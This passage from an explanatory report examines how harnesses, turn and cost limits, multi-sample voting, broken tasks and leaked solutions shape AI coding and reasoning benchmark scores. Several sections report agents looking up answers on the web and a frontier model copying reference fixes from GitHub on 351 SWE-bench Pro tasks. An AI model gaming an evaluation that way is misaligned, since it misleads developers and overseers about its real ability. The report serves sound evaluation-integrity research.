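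Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked web access in all later ones. If they had kept the discarded runs, a comparison between a Qwen model and a Claude model would partly have measured how often each model looked up the answer, even with the same harness and tasks.

With the web blocked, no harness was clearly best. On the hard tasks, each of the three had the highest pass rate with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the highest with the remaining model. Averaged over all seven models, the largest difference between two harnesses was 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

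Liu and Han also counted how many tasks passed in one run and failed in another. At the median, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. If a harness were better at certain tasks, it should have outperformed the other harness on those tasks again in the rerun. In 12 cases, exactly one of two harnesses passed the task in each run. The same harness passed both times in five of those cases and a different one passed each time in seven, about what chance would produce.

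Those counts alone don't show that the harnesses were equally good, because 13% of outcomes could all change in favor of one harness. In the larger group of tasks, which allows a firmer test, eight of the 12 differences between two harnesses on the same model were within 5 points, judging by the 90% confidence intervals. The other four all involved OpenCode with one of two Qwen models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, which send the most and the least text with each step, differed by an average of 0.2 points.

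One of the reruns shows that a single run can mislead. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger group, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a gap that would have passed the usual test of statistical significance. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

Some harness effects were real, but whether a harness raised or lowered scores depended on the model. Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of the larger group in OpenCode, compared with 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The most likely cause is a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way, and 33 of them failed. When the limit was raised on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to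 99 in 146 attempts, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best on the hard tasks with OpenCode. It solved 27 of 45 in each of its two OpenCode runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the larger group of tasks, it scored almost the same in the two harnesses. A developer who tested one harness on one model could honestly report a large gain that disappears with another model or set of tasks.

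The study is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. With 45 tasks, it would have detected a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while with 445 it could reliably detect differences of about 5 points. It covers only three well-developed harnesses, all of which let the model work step by step, so it doesn't contradict the early SWE-bench results in which GPT-4 gained many points by moving from a single reply to an agent harness. Switching a recent model from one good agent harness to another usually adds few points.

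The choice of harness had a clearer effect on cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, an attempt in Claude Code cost three to four times as much as one in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in successes. Such differences affect scores when a tester sets a tight token budget. Liu and Han recalculated one set of results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, counting an attempt as a failure if the model had written more than about 7,900 tokens. The three scores, which had been just under 83% and within 0.2 points of one another, fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. The calculation is only a rough guide to a real test with that budget, because a harness designed for the limit might have prompted the model to be brief.

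### Why other tests show larger gaps

The differences are much larger on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical tasks in a command-line terminal. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine harnesses that all used Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Code scored lowest, at 58.0%, and a harness called ForgeCode scored highest, at 79.8%.

The published margins of error for those two scores are below 3 points, so rerun noise can't account for the 22-point gap between them. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard for the current version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, also requires at least five attempts per task. Gorinova and colleagues work for Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, so they have an interest in showing that harnesses matter, but the scores they cite are public.

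Part of the gap may arise because developers can adjust their harnesses to the benchmark before submitting results to a leaderboard, whereas Liu and Han left most settings as shipped. They also ran their three harnesses once on 50 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with a much weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which solved 19 or 20 tasks with each harness. This test included none of the harnesses that scored highest with Claude, so it doesn't refute the leaderboard.

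The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, shows even wider gaps. Its SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 randomly chosen tasks, which models attempt with either SWE-Agent or a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-Agent and 34% with the general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o3 scored 46% and 0%.

Most of these scores come from single runs, and with only 50 tasks, chance can change a score considerably. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the few models with two runs in the same harness, scored 54% in one and 68% in the other. But chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 34 or 46 points. A model that solves 23 of 50 tasks in one harness and none in another probably couldn't work with the second harness at all. For instance, it might write its commands in a format that the harness can't parse.

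The general-purpose harness sometimes does better than a specialised one. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research, Claude-3.7 Sonnet High (February 2025) scored 37.8% with the general-purpose harness and 24.4% with the more specialised CORE-Agent.

The quality of the adapter, the code that links a harness to the benchmark, can affect scores even more. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Anyone who saw only the lower score might have blamed the harness or the model.

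Scores also depend on how well the harness suits the model. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2, a model trained for agentic programming, averaged 63.5% in nano-agent but only 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Each average comes from ten runs, and the gap is far larger than the variation between runs. One possible cause is that Devstral-2 had learned to work with different tools. Liu and Han mention another study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when run in another.

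The strength of the model may explain more of the disagreement. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses SWE-bench Verified leaderboard results to compare the same two Claude models in several harnesses. The scores below are calculated from the paper's reported gains over mini-SWE-agent.

| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% | 66.4% |
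| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| Rise between models | 12.1 points | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |

The more elaborate harnesses helped the older model more. OpenHands added 13.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score and 5.5 to Claude Sonnet 4's. The measured progress between the models therefore depends on the harness, even when both models use the same one. Moving from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in mini-SWE-agent to Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands would have raised the score by 17.6 points. The model accounts for 12.1 of those points if it is changed first, but only 4.0 if the harness is changed first. These figures need some caution because systems on a leaderboard may choose among several attempts, and any improvement from doing so would count here as a harness gain.

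Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison of OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Across five Qwen models, OpenCode's lead shrank steadily from about 6 points with the weakest to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, by contrast, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, helped the intermediate ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex harness, while a strong one can repair most faults without it. These leads are uncertain by a few points, since 2.7 points on 300 tasks is only eight tasks.

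A harness can also add less on an easy benchmark. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of 391 tasks from their larger group in each of the three harnesses, so a better harness could have raised those scores by at most 7 points.

Harder and less familiar work showed the opposite pattern. In ProgramBench, a model must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the full benchmark, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code.

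To find out where such gains come from, Hu and colleagues added features to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. With Qwen3.7-Max, file-handling tools raised the ProgramBench score by 4.6 points. Helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised it by 5.9 points. Compaction, which shortens the model's working history, lowered it by 4.9 points, perhaps because it left out requirements the model still needed. If other open-ended benchmarks behave the same way, harnesses will add most to the scores of the newest models on the newest tests, where developers look for signs of rapid progress.

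## SWE-bench Pro: from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

By mid-2025 leading models were solving more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. The data company Scale AI therefore built a harder variant, described in *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI left out small edits, so the average human solution changes 107 lines across four files. It also took no more than about 100 tasks from any project, whereas Django alone had supplied over a third of the original SWE-bench.

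Most published scores are for the public split, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale keeps another 858 tasks secret to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. The last 276 come from start-ups' private code, and Scale publishes only the scores for these. Human writers added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names that the hidden tests expect, to avoid the guesswork that had spoiled many older tasks.

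In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that frontier models had improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public split in eight months. It did not name the models. The lower figure matches GPT-5's score in Scale's first results, from September 2025. The higher figure matches the score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, according to CodingFleet, a site that tracks coding benchmarks.

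### GPT-5 with looser limits

Scale ran the models in the SWE-Agent harness. In the first runs, Scale stopped each attempt after 50 turns (a turn is one reply from the model) or $2 of spending. The first version of the paper gives a limit of 200 turns, but the November 2025 revision and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard both give 50 for the older runs. Scale later retested some of the same models with a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit, and the new scores appear in the revised paper and on the leaderboard.

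| Model | 50 turns, $2 | 250 turns, no cost limit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 23.3% | not published | |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9% | 41.8% | 15.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 42.7% | 25.1 points |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks in writing before it replies. Raising it added 2.6 points to GPT-5's score, and the looser limits added far more. Claude Sonnet 4, which had been well behind GPT-5, gained enough to match it.

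The first paper hints that the limits were too tight. Of the failed runs, 63% of GPT-5's and 58% of Claude Sonnet 4's ended before the model submitted a repair. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 sort these runs by cause, but the categories were tool errors, overlong histories and endless loops. None covered running out of turns or money, so the analysis could not show how often that happened.

GPT-5's score of 41.8% is uncertain. An earlier page, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, gives 36.3% under the same looser limits and warns that the results might change. GPT-5 also had trouble with the harness in those runs, despite the looser limits. An outside count, nilenso's *Reference Tables*, shows that GPT-5 submitted nothing on 107 of 730 tasks, and that the harness recorded an error alongside its submission on another 185. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 12 and 75.

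Using the later score, higher reasoning effort accounts for 2.6 points of the 57-point rise and looser limits account for 15.9. The remaining 38.5 points, about two thirds of the rise, come from everything else. Using the earlier score of 36.3%, the remainder would be 44 points.

This split changes the conditions first and the model second. The reverse order requires a score for Claude Fable 5 with limits of 50 turns and $2, but Scale's leaderboard has no entry for that model. The score would probably be well below 80.3%. Fable 5 costs $50 per million output tokens, so $2 would buy at most 40,000 of them, even if input tokens were free. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which newer Claude models in Claude Code cost an average of $2.90 per task, more than the original $2 cap.

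Some comparisons between the public and private tasks also mix scores from the old and new limits. Wombatech, a website that compares model scores, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones, a drop of almost 34 points. Most of that drop comes from the change of limits, because the 9.1% is from Scale's first runs, when the same model scored only 17.6% on the public tasks.

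### Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses

The remaining 38.5 points can't all go to the model either, because Anthropic reported Fable 5's score from its own set-up.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's own test, which used SWE-Agent and the looser limits. Scale's leaderboard lists that score with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues compare it with 55.4% for the same model in Claude Code and attribute the 9.5-point gap to the harness. The 55.4% is less well supported, because Zhang and colleagues credit it to the software vendor Morph and it is higher than Anthropic's own result of 51.6%, which appears in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS). Using Anthropic's figure, a safer estimate of the gap is about 6 points, and even that may include differences in limits.

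CAIS ran several models in Terminus-2, a simple harness that offers only a command line. Its results differ from both Scale's and the developers'.

| Model | Scale | CAIS | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.9% | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 50.5% | 57.7% |

GPT-5.4 scores 7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 in Scale's tests but 6 points lower in CAIS's. Scale used mini-SWE-agent for those two models, so the scores in its column come from two different harnesses.

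CAIS also found that GPT-5 scored 25 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, than in Terminus-2. For GPT-5.4, the difference was only 4 points. If GPT-5 would also have done better in Codex than in SWE-Agent, then 41.8% is too low a baseline for comparison with a Claude model in Anthropic's preferred set-up, and the gain from better models is smaller than 38.5 points.

Scale's leaderboard is the closest thing to a common test. Its top score under the looser limits has risen about 19 points, from 42.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 61.5% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Part of that gain may come from the switch to mini-SWE-agent, and the leaderboard doesn't include the model that set the 80.3% record, so it doesn't show how much of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3% came from better models.

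### Broken tasks and copied solutions

In the same July post, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its software environment, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, which led to a count of 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks, so some faults may have been missed.

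Some tasks are unfairly hard because the tests require unstated details, as in SWE-bench Verified, or because the instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. Others are too easy because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes.

Claude Fable 5's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks (219) are broken, only 512 are sound, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, it solved 368 of the sound ones, or 72%. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 100%.

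Weak tests don't explain all of those passes. OpenAI's agents identified weak tests as the main fault in 30 tasks, and its engineers did so in 69. Even if Fable 5 passed all of these, it must also have passed at least 26 tasks with other faults by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers'. A capable model can sometimes infer a missing detail from the surrounding code, so some "broken" tasks can still be solved. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about a separate audit of the whole public set, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable, which would limit an honest score to between 76% and 85%.

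The model might also have remembered the published fix or looked it up. CAIS found that agents could search a project's stored history for the fix, or download the fixed code from GitHub, unless the tester blocked both routes. Dan and colleagues describe a frontier model that copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks, a loss equal to 16 points on the public split. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because of such copying, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. How much copying contributed to the 80.3% depends on how well Anthropic blocked these routes.

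### The repaired version

Scale AI and the developer Reflection AI released a second version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues changed 391 of the 731 public tasks and removed 89, which left 642. The 480 changed or removed tasks make up 66% of the public tasks, but this is not a new estimate of the share that was broken. For 223 tasks, they changed only the grading files, often to run the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite, and another 15 edits fixed no defect.

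When the instructions left out something the tests required, engineers added it. They usually discarded tasks whose tests were faulty. To check the corrected instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution used them to write a repair, and that repair had to pass the hidden tests. The new set-up also blocks web access while the model works and grades its repair in a fresh copy of the software, so tampering outside the repair has no effect.

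Scores on the new version are close to the maximum. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 99.1%, both in Claude Code, while GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. The weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%.

Fable 5.1, a minor release, scored 19 points above Fable 5's 80.3%, but on a new version of the benchmark. Discarding tasks could explain at most 11 of those points, since Fable 5 would score 91.4% if all 587 of its successes were among the 642 remaining tasks. The other 8 or so must come from the repairs, the new grading or a better model. Separating these effects would require testing Fable 5 on the new version.

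The repairs raised some scores. In one task, a correct solution has to update an example configuration file that the hidden tests also change. The old grader couldn't combine the two edits and recorded a failure. This fault caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3 on the old version and none on the new one. In a sample of 27 tasks with corrected instructions, every system tested on the old version had failed 18, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

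There are still reasons for some caution about the near-perfect scores. Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by studying failed runs of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so they were more likely to notice when a task wrongly rejected a solution from one of those models than from another model. Blocking the web also doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix it saw in training.

### Why the harness explained only 0.3% of the variance

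Dan and colleagues also ran three open models (GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling) in three harnesses on all 642 tasks, with one attempt per combination. They calculated how much of the variance in pass/fail outcomes each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and harness for another 0.36%. The other 65% was variation within tasks that none of these factors explained, including chance differences between reruns.

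The choice of model can explain a small share of the variance in outcomes even when scores differ widely. Suppose two models solve 40% and 60% of a benchmark. The average success rate is 0.5, so the variance of the individual outcomes is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each model's score is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance due to the model is 0.1² = 0.01. The model therefore explains only 4% of the variance, although one model solves 50% more tasks than the other.

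In this study, the model's 2.65% corresponds to average scores ranging from 88.5% for Inkling to 97.1% for Kimi K3. The harness's 0.29% corresponds to averages ranging from 92.2% in the Pi harness to 95.2% in OpenCode. Inkling's score differed by 7.5 points between those two harnesses.

The model's share is about nine times the harness's, largely because Inkling is much weaker than the other two models. This is compatible with the claim by Zhang and colleagues that the harness often matters more, since their claim concerns models of similar ability. Without Inkling, the models' averages differ by 0.9 points, while changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7. All of these differences are small, partly because the scores are so close to 100%.

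The study also gave every combination the same limits, the condition that had mattered most for GPT-5. Each had 50 minutes per task and no cap on turns or total tokens, so the 0.3% doesn't measure the effect of tighter limits. Tighter limits could well have widened the score gap between harnesses, because Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, for scores only 1.6 points apart.

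## Reasoning scores built from many samples: Gemini Ultra, Grok 3 and OpenAI's o3

Exam questions and short puzzles need little software around the model, so a tester who wants a higher score usually samples many answers from the model and combines them into one. Google, OpenAI and xAI each promoted a score produced this way between December 2023 and February 2025. Newer models have long since surpassed the models they tested.

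### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to physics. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it compared the model's 90.0% on MMLU with GPT-4's 86.4%. OpenAI had obtained GPT-4's score by showing the model five worked examples and marking its direct answer. Google had Gemini Ultra write out its reasoning 32 times for each question and then combined the 32 answers.

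If enough of the samples agreed, Google used the majority answer. Otherwise, it used the greedy answer, which the model gives by always picking the most likely next token. Google chose the cut-off for agreement for each model individually, using a separate set of questions. Its report, *Gemini* (2023), gives both models' scores with this rule and with two simpler methods, all with written-out reasoning.

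| | One greedy answer | Majority vote of 32 | Google's rule with 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 84.0% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Gemini Ultra's lead | −0.2 points | −2.3 points | 2.7 points |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 only with the method Google used for its headline score. The two models were level when they gave one answer per question, and GPT-4 was ahead with a simple majority vote.

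The table also shows where Gemini Ultra's extra points came from. Google's rule used the voted answer on questions where the samples agreed and the greedy answer where they disagreed. Voting gained 6.0 points on the first group and would have lost 5.0 on the second, so a simple vote on every question gained only 1.0 point over the greedy method. GPT-4 gained 3.1 points from voting and nothing more from the cut-off.

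Google did not fit the rule to the test questions, and a user could apply it to any multiple-choice question by paying for the extra answers. But the 90.0% score was six points higher than Gemini Ultra's score with a single answer, and most of that gain came from a method that happened to help Gemini Ultra much more than the competing model.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a chart of scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. The chart placed two versions of its new model, Grok 3, above o3-mini-high, OpenAI's strongest available model at the time. Grok 3's scores included a majority vote over 64 answers. According to ChainCatcher's *OpenAI employees publicly accused xAI's latest AI model Grok3 of having misleading benchmark results* (2025), OpenAI staff complained that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score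 under the same voting method.

AIME suits majority voting because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With a single attempt, however, the order was reversed, and Data Phoenix gives 86.6% for o3-mini-high, 82% for Grok 3 mini and 77.3% for Grok 3. xAI included both Grok figures in its announcement, but Grok 3's first place depended on majority voting. The single-attempt ranking is also uncertain. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so o3-mini-high's lead over Grok 3 mini amounts to less than one and a half questions, and o3-mini-high's score came from a different tester, the website MathArena.

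Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Even if he was right, the comparison wasn't like-for-like. The chart has no score for o3-mini-high from a 64-answer vote, so it doesn't show which model was better with voting.

### The o3 preview on ARC-AGI-1

OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The highlights included its score on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

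ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, then tested a preview of o3 on 100 unpublished tasks, using two levels of compute that OpenAI had chosen.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
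| Tokens for all 100 tasks | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

ARC Prize said the high-compute run used about 172 times as much compute as the other run. Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the extra compute was used to generate more samples rather than longer ones.

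Since the model and the tasks stayed the same, the 11.8-point gain came from the test conditions. With six samples, each solved task cost about $35. The high-compute run cost roughly $453,000 more and solved about 12 more tasks, or about $38,000 for each additional one. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task. On 400 public tasks, the same increase in samples raised the score from 82.8% to 91.5%, so the gain was not limited to the smaller set.

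The costs are estimates, because o3 had no public price at the time. ARC Prize has since revised them twice, most recently using the $80 per million tokens charged for the later product o3-pro, so older articles give different figures. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, quoted $6,677 for the low-compute run on the public tasks. ARC Prize's table now gives $66,772 for that run, but its 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at $80 per million. ARC Prize probably missed this figure in its last revision.

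It is much harder to say how much of the rise from GPT-4o's 5% to the preview's 75.7% came from sampling, because ARC Prize did not publish a score with one sample per task. It also did not know how o3 turned its samples into an answer. It speculated that a second model judged different lines of reasoning and steered the search. If so, the method was more elaborate than a majority vote.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and wrote its analysis, argued that the model deserved most of the credit. He said no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to such a score, because older models could recall methods from their training but not combine them into a new one for an unfamiliar puzzle. The near-zero scores of several generations of large models support this view. But Chollet also noted that brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, and that a large combination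 of programs from a public competition, each using little compute, could now score 81% on a separate private set. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 therefore didn't require a general reasoning model.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks. Those tasks are meant for training, and are similar to the 100 test tasks but separate from them. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not estimate how many points it had added.

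### The released o3 on the same puzzles

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize ran it on the same set of 100 tasks. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives scores of 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort the model returned no result for seven tasks, which ARC Prize counted as failures. Even if it had solved all seven, it would have reached only 60%.

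At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, which is close to the preview's scores. It tended to finish the easier puzzles first, and weaker models tended to fail the tasks it left unanswered. Counting those tasks as wrong would give a score of about 30%, so its true score at high effort is very uncertain. ARC Prize regarded 82% as an upper limit at best and left the figure off its leaderboard.

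The drop from the preview's best score to the released model's 53% was 34.5 points. Cutting the number of samples from 1,024 to 6 accounts for 11.8 points if that change comes first. The other 22.7 points can't be divided further, because OpenAI had changed several things at once:

- The released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and other products.
- It could take in images, while the preview handled only text.
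- OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI tasks, though it had probably met some of them online.
- It had less compute available for each task.

Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the released o3 was more optimised for practical use and speed, according to Dataconomy (2025). ARC Prize said, in a post that TechCrunch quoted, that every compute level of the released o3 was smaller than the version it had tested in December.

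ARC Prize has not published a score for either model with the other's compute settings. Even those scores would not separate the effect of training on ARC-AGI puzzles from the effects of the other changes to the model.

The preview's score also makes later progress hard to see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page that compares that model with others, lists ARC-AGI-1 scores of 59% for o3-pro, which OpenAI released on June 10, 2025, and 66% for GPT-5, released in August. Among the released models, the best score rose from 53% to 66% in four months, but a chart that included the preview's 87.5% would suggest that OpenAI's models became much worse at reasoning and only partly recovered. The tests of the released models may still differ in reasoning effort, but none used the preview's thousand samples per puzzle.

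### 25% or 10% on FrontierMath

At the same December event, OpenAI announced a result on FrontierMath, a set of original and mostly unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. According to a transcript on the website Coconote, OpenAI claimed that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems and that o3 solved more than 25% "in aggressive test time settings".

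Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and found it solved about 10% of the problems, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports. OpenAI's December chart had already included a second, lower score for o3 that matched this result, according to an article on BusinessGhana.

OpenAI did not explain the difference between the two scores in that chart. Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch AI, noted that the announcement of the smaller o3-mini had also given two scores, one of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. Epoch AI's test of o3-mini gave 11%. Glazer suggested that the higher scores might reflect extreme compute, tools, a better harness, majority voting or a combination of these, and he doubted that the public could get such performance from the model.

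Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why its results differed from OpenAI's: a more powerful harness, more compute, or a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems from a November 2024 version, while Epoch AI used 290 from a February 2025 version.

The change in problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on the older set means about 45 solved problems. If all 180 were still in the newer set and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, still well above Epoch AI's result. The score could have been lower if Epoch AI had moved some of the solved problems to its public set, but that set has only ten problems. If all ten were among the 45, o3 would still have scored 12%.

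More compute could easily produce a gap of this size. Epoch AI later measured how repeated attempts affected GPT-5's score on the 290 problems of Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. GPT-5 solved 29% with one attempt, 39% in at least one of four and 46% in at least one of 32. The gains shrank as attempts increased, with 5.4 points added by going from one to two but only 1.5 by going from 16 to 32. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

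GPT-5's 17-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between o3's two scores. However, GPT-5's 46% is a pass@32 score, and a majority vote would probably have produced a smaller gain. OpenAI has not said how many samples o3 drew or how it chose among them, so GPT-5's results show only that sampling could plausibly explain the gap between o3's scores.

Epoch AI's token limit may also have lowered o3's score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models were increasingly running out. It had tested o3 seven months earlier, when the limit would have been about 100,000 tokens, but it has not said how often o3 reached that limit.

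When OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025, it listed a third FrontierMath score for o3. The released model scored 15.8% with high reasoning effort and access to Python. That is about 6 points above Epoch AI's figure for the same model, a gap that might come from the harness, the compute, the problem set or chance. It is also about 9 points below the December score, which could reflect the heavier sampling in December, the change of model or both.

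OpenAI listed GPT-5 at 26.3% in the same table, 10.5 points above the released o3. That comparison is much closer to like-for-like than one with December's 25%, which would show almost no progress in eight months. The difference suggests that the aggressive settings used in December had hidden nearly all of the next model's improvement.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, which raised a further doubt about its scores. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the institute had not been clear enough about this arrangement. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the solutions, except those Epoch AI holds back.

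If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this check for a much later model, GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, and the model solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest. But on Tier 4, a set of 48 harder problems that Epoch AI added in 2025, it solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 that it could not.

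Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two went in opposite directions, so there is no sign that access helped. But the groups of held-back problems are too small for the check to have detected a modest advantage. The check also isn't direct evidence about o3, a different model that was tested on a smaller version of the benchmark.

### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

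In November 2026, the model comparison website AnotherWrapper (2026) listed GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 in joint first place on ARC-AGI-1, with 98.5%. That is slightly more than either of the two people scored on the original private tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $3.75 per million output tokens, compared with the $80 that ARC Prize used to price the o3 preview. Epoch AI lists a best score of 96% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, where the released o3 scored below 3%. ARC Prize has since moved on to ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

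FrontierMath has changed more, because many of its problems turned out to be faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review with the help of AI had found apparently fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human reviewers had checked them, the institute published a corrected version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the changes:

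| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Problems now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The corrections and removals affected 42% of the problems. Epoch AI rescored some models, and Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of its posts, reports that their scores rose while their ranking stayed much the same. FrontierMath scores from before June 2026, including o3's, are therefore not comparable with current ones.

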